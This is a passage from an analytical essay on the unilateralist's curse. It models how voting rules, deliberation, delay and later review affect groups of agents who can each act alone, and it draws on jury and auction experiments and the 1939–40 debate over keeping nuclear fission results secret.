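A rule that requires a quarter of the votes shows why requiring a fraction works. In equilibrium, each agent votes for the step 36 percent of the time in the good state and 16 percent of the time in the bad one, whether the group has twelve members or a hundred. The required 25 percent lies between these rates. In a small group, chance can easily push the actual share of votes to the wrong side of 25 percent, but in a large group it rarely does. With a hundred members, the chance of rejecting the step in the good state is about 1 percent or less, and so is the chance of taking it in the bad state.

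Requiring a fixed number of agents doesn't have this effect. Suppose that the step needs k agents, however large the group becomes. An agent is now decisive when exactly k − 1 others act. By the Poisson approximation, the probability of this is e^(−λ)λ^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!, with λ equal to λG in the good state and λB in the bad one. Since λG = MλB, where M is 7/3 at this accuracy, the likelihood ratio of being decisive is

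M^(k − 1) × e^(−(λG − λB))

An agent with a good signal multiplies this by M. With a threshold of 0.5, she is indifferent when the product is 1, so λG − λB = k ln M, and therefore

λB = k ln M / (M − 1)

The expected number of actors thus rises in proportion to k but doesn't depend on n. Both errors again settle at positive levels.

| Agents required, k | Wrongful action in a very large group | Wrongful silence in a very large group |
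|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 22% | 14% |
| 10 | 11% | 8% |

Requiring one seconder reduces both errors, but their average is still 28 percent, only slightly better than a single decider's. Even if ten agents must agree to act, a very large group makes more mistakes than eleven agents voting by majority. A seconder helps naive agents even less. When ten of them can take a harmful step, at least two receive signals favoring it 85 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for at least one. As more naive agents join, both figures approach 100 percent.

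### The principle of conformity in practice

Agents can follow Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity by sharing their data and reasoning, by adjusting their own estimates to account for the curse, or by deferring to a group, a person or an institution when they decide whether to act.

Sharing data addresses the problem most directly, but it takes longer as the group grows, and even fully informed people sometimes still disagree. Existing laws and customs can help because people already accept them. For instance, after two studies that some thought could help people develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and to seek outside advice. But deferring to national laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the country that most favours an action is the most likely to allow it.

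A group without a procedure can also create one. In mid-1974, many American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who can't hold a vote imagine one. An agent takes the step only if she judges that most of the agents who could take it would favour it. This works well if she can predict the others' opinions, but in the two-signal model her only evidence about them is her own signal. If her signal is good, the probability that any other agent's is also good is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. She will therefore predict a majority in favour and act, just as a naive agent would.

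Bostrom and colleagues say the imagined vote should still mitigate the curse somewhat, as long as the most optimistic agents realise they are unusually optimistic. To realise this, they need some knowledge of what others think, and a little may not be enough. Suppose each of ten agents knows the opinions of two different outsiders, whose signals are as reliable as her own, and acts if at least two of the three signals are favourable. The chance of a harmful action falls only from 97 to 91 percent.

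The result also depends on who is included in the imagined vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the documents would have voted against leaking them. They suggest that a wider imagined electorate might have approved, so the principle may not have required Ellsberg to stay silent. However, an agent who can decide whom to include may be able to get the result they already favor.

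Bostrom and colleagues compare the remedies by plotting the expected payoff of five agents for steps of different values. The next table gives the average of such payoffs in their model with normally distributed values and errors.

| Procedure for five agents | Average gain per step |
|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 0.28 |
| Each uses the best common threshold | 0.33 |
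| Majority vote | 0.35 |
| All share their estimates | 0.36 |
| Somebody knows the true value | 0.40 |

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a majority vote is close to the best possible result, and that the tallest-decides rule and the common threshold do nearly as well without communication. The averages support this for the vote and the threshold, but not for the tallest-decides rule, which loses almost a third of the possible gain. Its average stays at 0.28 as the group grows, while careful agents using the best threshold reach 0.37 with a hundred members.

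### Talking before anyone acts

A group that can talk may not need a binding vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with a model in which jurors communicate before deciding. They hold a nonbinding straw vote, see the result, and then cast their real votes.

Suppose eleven altruists hold a straw vote on publishing. If they share a threshold of 0.5, each has reason to report her signal honestly. Her report changes the outcome only when the other ten are evenly divided, and in that case her true signal favours the choice that is best for everyone. Once the result is known, they all agree about publication, so none of them has reason to go against it, even though any one could still publish alone. Their error rate is 8 percent, the same as under a majority vote.

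Coughlan concludes that if jurors can communicate, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions and unanimity performs better than any other rule. He reaches the same conclusion for juries that can end in a mistrial, but the mistrial argument doesn't apply to unilateral action, because it assumes that both conviction and acquittal require agreement. A lone dissenter on such a jury can cause only a hung jury, while a scientist can publish without anyone else's agreement.

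Honesty becomes much harder to sustain if agents disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) gives an example with three jurors, which can be adapted to three altruists. Two are eager and would take the step unless all three signals were bad. The third is cautious and wants it only if all three are good.

Suppose the cautious agent has a good signal. If either of the two eager agents also has one, they will both act whatever she reports, so her report matters only when both of their signals are bad. The probability of the good state is then 30 percent, which is high enough for them to act but too low for her. If she reports honestly, they will act. If she claims that her signal was bad too, they will think the probability is only 7 percent and hold back, so she has a reason to lie.

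When anyone can act alone, cautious people have a reason to hide encouraging evidence, because they can't control how others will use it. In this example, the eager agents have no similar reason to exaggerate, since either of them could act anyway.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty under unanimity requires everyone to know that they would all agree about every possible set of evidence. If agents are unsure of one another's standards, honesty is easier to sustain under majority rule, because the cautious agent might be talking to two colleagues who are also cautious and have good signals. By hiding her own good signal, she would prevent a step that all three wanted. She wouldn't face this risk if she could act alone, since she could take the step after the discussion.

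In their example, if signals are 70 percent accurate, everyone can be honest under majority rule when each colleague has a 43 to 57 percent chance of being eager. At 90 percent accuracy, the range widens to 26 to 74 percent. This result requires uncertainty about people's standards, so Austen-Smith and Feddersen warn that making members declare their biases before a discussion can discourage them from sharing what they know.

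Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any form of communication before the vote, including several rounds and private messages. They find that all voting rules short of unanimity then have the same possible equilibrium outcomes. The members settle on a decision while talking and all vote for it, so no single member can overturn it by voting differently. Under unanimity, one member can, so fewer outcomes are possible. Discussion may therefore achieve less for altruists who can each act alone than it would if the group could also enforce a majority decision.

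Group members can sometimes honestly share everything they know even when they may later disagree about what to do. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) finds this in a jury model extended to richer evidence, where it matters whether different pieces of information are consistent with each other.

### When discussion would spread the hazard

A scientist who learns how to make a virus airborne can't ask outsiders whether to publish the method without revealing it to them. She can discuss it safely with people who already have the method, if she can find them. They need to exchange only their judgments about publication. A trusted person who knew who they were could collect their votes without introducing them to one another. But a public search for them would reveal that the method exists, which could help somebody rediscover it.

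If the scientists can't find one another, each might consult a few people in confidence. Suppose every scientist in a very large group gets two independent opinions, each as accurate as her own signal. Careful scientists would then act only if all three signals were good, and even then only some of the time. Three good signals have a likelihood ratio of (7/3)³, or 12.7, so by the formula for evidence with a ceiling, the group takes 20 percent of harmful steps and misses 6 percent of good ones, compared with 47 and 23 percent without consultation. But this assumes that the people consulted keep the secret. They could publish too, so consulting two people per scientist could triple the number of potential publishers.

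Giving the decision to one body limits this spread. If all the scientists send their results to the same reviewer and abide by her verdict, only one more person learns the method, and she finds out how many groups have it. If even this is impossible, each scientist can only raise their own standard of evidence or follow a rule agreed in advance. They could follow a rule that nobody publishes certain kinds of results without approval even if they didn't know who else had the result, which they would need to know to follow the tallest-decides rule.

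### Waiting to see what others do

People who hold a dangerous finding for months may notice that nobody else has published it, but this does not necessarily help them decide better. Dekel and Piccione show that, under unanimity, the order in which people vote makes essentially no difference to the equilibria. Their result applies directly to a step that any agent can take alone.

Suppose that ten agents decide one after another. By her turn, the last agent has seen the other nine stay silent. This tells her nothing new, because a careful agent deciding at the same time as the others already allows for their silence. In the symmetric equilibrium, every agent acts on 21 percent of her good signals, whatever her place in the order, and the group's errors are the same as when all ten decide at once.

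Giving agents repeated chances to act doesn't help either. Until somebody acts, agents can observe only that nobody has acted yet, so each agent can decide at the start whether she would eventually act and how long she would wait. Only the first decision affects whether the action is taken. Delay can still help if it gives agents time to find new evidence or one another.

Waiting is more informative when one person's action doesn't settle the matter for everyone. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies investors whose payoffs depend on their own choices and the state of the world, but not on what others do. Each would like to see whether others invest before risking her own money, but if everyone waits, nobody learns anything.

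According to lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University, when investors randomise, each one's chance of investing in a given period approaches zero as the number of players grows, but the number who invest in that period approaches a fixed probability distribution. Careful altruists show a similar difference between individual and group behaviour. In Chamley and Gale's model, once the group is large enough, adding players only increases the number who delay. The investors also gain nothing on average from watching one another, because what they lose by waiting cancels the benefit.

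In a very large market, a period with almost no investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. Once a small share of the investors have acted, the rest can infer the true state and follow or stay out. Altruists cannot learn from each other's actions in this way, because the first publication of the virus is the outcome they wanted to avoid.

Murto and Välimäki (2011), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, find a similar loss when players choose when to invest. Even if a large group's combined information would be accurate enough for ideal decisions, the outcome remains partly random and players invest too late.

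Watching others' choices over a longer period still reveals little of what they know. In Harel, Mossel and colleagues' *Rational Groupthink* (2014), agents receive new private signals in every period and see what everyone chose in earlier ones. As in the investment models, each agent's payoff depends only on her own choice. If signals are normally distributed, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. The choices reveal at most 4/n of the group's private information, or 4 percent in a group of a hundred.

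This happens because early agreement discourages dissent. If most agents make the wrong choice at first, the others' behaviour gives each of them strong evidence for it. An agent then needs very convincing new signals of her own before she departs from the consensus, so for a long time nobody does, which makes the consensus look even stronger. Harel and colleagues prove that if all the agents keep making the wrong choice for long enough, each agent's private signals will almost certainly favour the right choice.

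They find a related problem in early periods if each agent's signal weakens as the group grows, so that the total information stays the same. Everyone in a very large group then almost certainly follows the first period's majority for many periods, and in their example that majority is right at most 84 percent of the time. But if the quality of each signal stays fixed, a larger group does better early on, and its choices from the second period onwards become almost certainly correct.

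This is consistent with Mossel and Tamuz's model, where a second vote succeeds and each person has one signal of fixed quality. An initial vote can reveal a lot in a large group, but afterwards people need to share new evidence directly instead of waiting for others to change their choices. Otherwise, a group that has agreed not to publish would be slow to notice that publication had become safe, even if every member had found signs of it.

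### When somebody checks the step later

Early caution matters less if a later stage can stop a harmful step, as in Armstrong's example of the malaria drug. He thinks society often uses institutions this way to get good results from people whose individual judgments are biased or poor.

The model supports this when the later check is reliable. Suppose a review stops 90 percent of harmful steps and approves every good one. A lone agent should send a step to review even if her signal is bad, because there is a 30 percent chance that the step is good and only a 7 percent chance that it is harmful and will pass. A hundred naive agents would propose nearly every step, so 10 percent of harmful ones would go ahead and almost no good ones would be missed. If the agents were careful but ignored the review, only 5 percent of harmful steps would go ahead, but 23 percent of good ones would be missed.

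Later checks may fail in the areas where Armstrong thinks the curse matters most. Reviews designed for ordinary research may be poor at judging small chances of disaster. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities. Sometimes no suitable institution exists. When companies added lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had little ability to control pollution. Regulators may also act too late on new technologies. A large technology company can give a product to many people at once, and if it is popular, governments are unlikely to remove it even when it harms others. Armstrong thinks a small company's mistake is easier to correct.

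A harmful step is also more likely to pass when there are more reviewers and approval from any one of them is enough. If ten countries each review the same harmful step, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will approve it. Review protects the group only if an agent whose proposal is rejected can't take it to another reviewer.

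## What experiments, auctions and one historical case show

The models predict how much more careful agents hold back as their number grows, but real people may not behave this way. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen called his jury theory "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason". In laboratory experiments, people hold back more as the group grows, but by less than the models predict. Most of the evidence comes from jury experiments, because jurors who must be unanimous to convict play the same game as altruists who can each act alone.

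### Groups of three and six

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave students private signals and had them decide in groups of three or six which of two states was true. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity, and some held a nonbinding straw vote first. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2007), in *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees*, report that signals were right 70 percent of the time in the groups that needed unanimity and held no straw vote. Each member of these groups earned 50 cents for a correct group decision and 5 cents for a wrong one. The two errors were therefore equally bad, so the threshold was 0.5.

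The next table restates the results in the altruists' terms, where a vote to acquit counts as acting and an "innocent" signal is a good one. It compares them with the careful agents' equilibrium and with how naive agents would act.

| Group | Acts on a good signal | Acts on a bad signal | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, observed | 64% | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| Three, careful agents | 69% | 0% | 50% | 14% |
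| Three, naive agents | 100% | 0% | 66% | 3% |
| Six, observed | 52% | 10% | 73% | 3% |
| Six, careful agents | 35% | 0% | 48% | 19% |
| Six, naive agents | 100% | 0% | 88% | below 0.1% |

Groups of three behaved much as the theory predicts. In groups of six, students with good signals acted less often, but the rate fell by only 12 percentage points instead of the predicted 34. The chance of wrongful action rose by 20 percentage points, although in theory it should hardly change when the group doubles from three to six.

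Part of the rise came from students with bad signals, who acted twice as often in the larger groups. Their extra mistakes offset the extra restraint of students with good signals, so in the bad state the average student acted about 23 percent of the time in both groups of three and groups of six. The expected number of actors in the bad state therefore doubled with the size of the group, from 0.7 to 1.4, as it would among naive agents. Among careful agents it would have stayed at about 0.6.

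These are small samples. The 73 percent comes from 26 group decisions, and the 3 percent is one mistake in 34. The gap between 73 and 48 percent is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the results with a "quantal response equilibrium", in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs them little, and everyone takes the others' mistakes into account. The observed rates make this plausible. Given how the other students behaved, acting on a bad signal cost a student about 15 cents on average in a group of three and about 8 cents in a group of six. It cost less in the larger group because somebody else was more likely to act anyway, and students there made the mistake twice as often.

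After a good signal, the choice mattered even less. A student who acted instead of staying silent gained about 1 cent in a group of three and lost about 1 cent in a group of six. Larger payments would not remove the difficulty. In equilibrium, careful agents are indifferent between acting and not acting on a good signal, so an agent who already holds back at close to the right rate gains little by finding the exact rate.

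Occasional mistakes also do more damage in larger groups. Suppose a hundred agents follow the careful rule, except that each acts on 1 percent of her bad signals. If none of them allows for the others' mistakes, the chance of wrongful action rises from 47 to 74 percent. The students acted on 5 to 10 percent of their bad signals.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer made a well-known prediction that juries could convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, but in the experiment they convicted fewer. Under unanimity one juror can block a conviction, just as one altruist can act alone, so for altruists this means that groups missed fewer good steps when anyone could act than when a majority had to agree. That is good news for a jury, whose main fear is a wrongful conviction, but less so for the scientists with the airborne virus, because the same readiness to act led the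 groups to take most of the harmful steps.

### Familiar colleagues and votes in turn

Students who meet only once may have no time to learn how the others behave. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with groups that stayed together for 30 decisions. The signals were slightly less accurate, at 67 percent. Students acted on 65 percent of their good signals in groups of three and 48 percent in groups of six, almost the same rates as among strangers. Wrongful action rose from 61 percent in groups of three to 73 percent in groups of six, although in theory it should have fallen slightly, from 54 to 52 percent.

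In the two-signal model, agents who learn one another's habits may gradually divide roles, so that one or two decide and the rest never act. It is unclear whether this happened in the groups of three. If two members had followed their signals and the third had always held back, members would have acted on 67 percent of their good signals, which is close to both the observed rate and the symmetric equilibrium. In groups of six, having only two deciders would have lowered that rate to 33 percent and the rate of wrongful action to 56 percent. Both observed rates were much higher, so the larger groups did not settle on one or two deciders within thirty rounds.

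Ali and colleagues also had some groups vote one after another in public. In theory, voting this way should make no difference to careful agents. Among strangers in groups of six, students who had seen nobody act before them acted on 38 percent of their good signals, close to the predicted 34 percent and well below the 52 percent in the secret vote. But groups of six that stayed together acted on 50 percent, about the same as when they voted in secret.

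Wrongful action in the groups of six was somewhat lower when members voted in turn, at 62 percent for strangers and 67 percent for permanent groups, compared with 73 percent for both in secret votes. Wrongful silence rose to 13 percent, from between 1 and 3 percent in secret votes. Ali and colleagues suggest that later voters may have imitated those who had already voted to convict. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, because decisions by the same people are not independent. Still, the figures fit the idea that people are more restrained when they have seen others stay silent than when they have to imagine it.

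### Imagining that nobody else will act

A student who holds back despite a good signal hasn't necessarily reasoned about being decisive. Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that one vote to acquit frees the defendant, so some people may vote to convict simply because they don't want to make the final decision. The jury experiments also can't separate poor reasoning from mistaken beliefs about the other players, because any vote is reasonable given some belief about what the others will do.

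Their own experiment removes that uncertainty. A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The subject knows how many there are of each colour but doesn't see the drawn ball. She votes for red or blue alongside two computerised voters that do see it, and earns 2 dollars if the majority names the right colour. If the ball is red, both computerised voters always vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and red otherwise.

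She should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the ball is blue. She can work this out without arithmetic by considering what must be true if her vote matters.

Without feedback, 79 percent of subjects still voted wrongly after many rounds. Detailed feedback after every round reduced this to 50 percent. Hints about when a vote matters did not solve the problem.

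When Esponda and Vespa then let new subjects see the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22 percent failed to draw the right conclusion from a disagreement. Of the subjects who succeeded, 79 percent failed when they then played the original version. Those who failed could learn from votes they had seen, but not from the votes the computers would have to cast for the subject's own vote to matter.

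A scientist deciding whether to publish is in the harder position, because she can only imagine that her colleagues have kept quiet. The experiment suggests that she would find the inference much easier if she knew that nine of them had held the same result for a year without publishing it. Finding out who else has a result may therefore help more than the theory of waiting implies.

Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, later connected the same weakness to other well-known errors, including overbidding in auctions. But Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that a large share of subjects behaved as if they understood when their votes mattered in several versions of the jury game. In another version most subjects failed, perhaps because the other players' strategies were counterintuitive. The share of people who can reason this way seems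 to depend heavily on how the problem looks to them, so it is risky to apply any one percentage to scientists or governments.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people how accurate their signals are. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, didn't tell their subjects either and still found strategic voting like that in earlier experiments, so the restraint doesn't depend on knowing exact probabilities.

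Uncertainty about accuracy can, however, make it more reasonable to follow one's own signal. *Unanimous Jury Voting with an Ambiguous Likelihood* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2019) shows this for voters who know only a range for the accuracy and judge each option by its worst case. In effect, they plan for the lowest accuracy in the range, at which their colleagues' silence is the weakest evidence against acting. For example, six altruists with a threshold of 0.1 should sometimes hold back despite a good signal if they know that their signals are 70 percent accurate. If the accuracy might be as low as 60 percent, altruists who plan for the worst case act on every good signal.

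Unlike these jury studies, the eight experiments by Lewis and colleagues were designed to test the unilateralist's curse. They used economic games with members of the public and scenarios for professionals such as doctors and judges. On the whole, participants acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high.

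Larger groups need more restraint, and careful agents become more reluctant to act as the group grows. But someone who mainly fears sole responsibility may become less reluctant, because others are more likely to share the blame.

Experiments on groups that can talk give more encouraging results. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion, in groups with shared or conflicting interests. Without discussion, outcomes differed clearly between the rules, as theory predicts. With discussion, they differed much less, and decisions improved under every rule. Subjects mostly shared what they knew, although theorists had worried that people with different standards would hide evidence from one another. A group whose members can each act alone may therefore gain more from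 talking than the theory guarantees, provided that the people with the dangerous result can find each other.

### What auctions add

Auctions test the same reasoning with more money at stake and, outside the laboratory, over many years. A rational bidder corrects more for the winner's curse when she has more rivals.

In an experiment published in 1986, Kagel and Levin studied bidders who already had experience of such auctions. In groups of three or four, they generally made a profit. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost money on average. They had learned to cope with the winner's curse in small groups, but this learning did not carry over to larger ones.

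More rivals also give a bidder a reason to bid higher, because she has to offer more to beat them. Kagel and Levin's bidders responded to this competition and neglected the fact that a winner has probably overestimated the item's value. Altruists don't have to outbid anybody, so they may find restraint easier, unless they are competing to publish first.

Bidders might also make mistakes because they misjudge their rivals. An experiment by Charness and Levin, which Esponda and Vespa describe, rules this out by having no rivals. Half of the cards in a deck are worth 20 and half are worth 119. A subject makes an offer for a card without knowing its value. If the offer is at least the card's value, she pays what she offered and receives one and a half times the card's value.

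An offer of 20 buys only the cheap cards and earns 10 half the time, for an average gain of 5. An offer of 119 buys every card, earning 59.5 on the expensive ones but losing 89 on the cheap ones, for an average loss of about 15. About half the subjects still chose the high offer. Like ignoring the silence of colleagues, this mistake comes from failing to ask what an accepted offer implies, though the two mistakes aren't identical.

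Professionals seem to do better. In a 2003 paper, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter studied American auctions, held between 1954 and 1970, for drilling rights in unexplored offshore areas. They compared the companies' bids with the value of the oil and gas that the tracts turned out to hold. The companies appeared to be aware of the winner's curse, and their bids were largely consistent with equilibrium. They can't have learned of the curse from Capen, Clapp and Campbell's article, which described it in 1971.

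Altruists probably would not learn the same lesson. An oil company bids on many tracts, finds out what the ones it wins are worth and pays for its own mistakes. If it overbids for long enough, it goes out of business. A scientist may face only one decision about a dangerous result in her career. If she keeps it secret, she may never discover whether publication would have done good, and if she publishes, other people bear most of the harm. Researchers who publish too readily are not reliably forced out of science and may well be promoted.

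The oil auctions show that organisations can learn the right kind of restraint when they have repeated feedback and strong incentives. Kagel and Levin's results suggest that people who learned this restraint in a small group may still need to learn it again when the group grows. Dangerous technologies can create this situation, because only three laboratories may be able to use a method at first, but thirty may be able to use it a few years later.

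### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists in several countries learned that a uranium nucleus can split, and they wanted to know whether it releases neutrons when it does. Enough neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Any good nuclear laboratory could run the experiment to find out.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to raise the idea of withholding such results. He promised to send a cable if his colleagues in America agreed to withhold them.

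At least five teams soon had relevant results. Joliot was working in Paris with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Columbia University in New York had two teams, one led by Szilard and Walter Zinn and the other by Enrico Fermi. Richard Roberts led another in Washington, and Joseph Rotblat was in Warsaw.

The physicists reached different conclusions about secrecy. Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility and disliked withholding results, but he went along with his colleagues. The two Columbia teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* in March and asked the journal to delay printing them. Bostrom and colleagues report that Rotblat at first vowed to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. They suggest that other physicists may have stayed silent for the same reason.

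The Paris team published its first paper, showing that fission releases neutrons, in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month, Szilard's colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that everyone hold back further results. Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about Roberts's work. He also noted that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived. The Columbia papers came out in April, and on 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the possibility of a bomb.

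This broadly matches the unilateralist's curse, because the team most willing to publish decided for all the others. Several details don't fit the models, however. Joliot's team had a private reward for publishing, because it was racing American laboratories for credit. It also believed the information was already getting out. A team that expects others to publish gives up the credit and protects nothing by holding back, as in the equilibrium where everybody acts.

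Another assumption of the models is that the step never happens if everyone stays silent. In this case, silence could only have delayed it, because other laboratories would have repeated the experiment before long. The teams had to weigh a delay of perhaps months, whose value depended on how soon war would come and who would make better use of the time.

A difference in thresholds describes the teams' disagreement better than a difference in signals, since independent errors in their evidence were not the main cause. The teams had read the same papers, were measuring the same quantity, and broadly agreed that fission released neutrons. They disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible and how far scientists should go to keep a secret.

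Unlike the agents in the basic model, they could also communicate, but none of them could make a decision that bound the others. Joliot's complaint about the missing cable shows how easily silence can mislead, because from Paris it could look as if Szilard's side had given up on secrecy when it had not.

It isn't clear that publication was a mistake, because it alerted physicists in Britain and America as well as in Germany, and the German project never came close to building a bomb. Rotblat changed his mind twice. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb justified telling his colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, although historians usually give more weight to a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat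 and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. That spring, the Columbia physicists withheld a measurement showing that pure carbon absorbs very few neutrons and that graphite was therefore suitable for a reactor. German physicists relied on a less favourable measurement and pursued heavy water, which was scarce, instead of graphite. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested.

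The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a system of voluntary censorship. Journal editors sent papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask the authors to delay publication. Withheld papers kept the date the journal had received them, so their authors could still establish priority when the papers appeared after the war.

This arrangement dealt with two of the problems of 1939 by protecting the credit of researchers who waited to publish and by having one committee decide instead of each team separately. Breit needed only the cooperation of American authors and editors, whereas Szilard had needed the consent of every laboratory in the race. But by then Europe was at war and Germany had occupied Paris, so it is impossible to say how much of the success was due to the design.

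The censorship also had a drawback that follows from the logic of the models. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.
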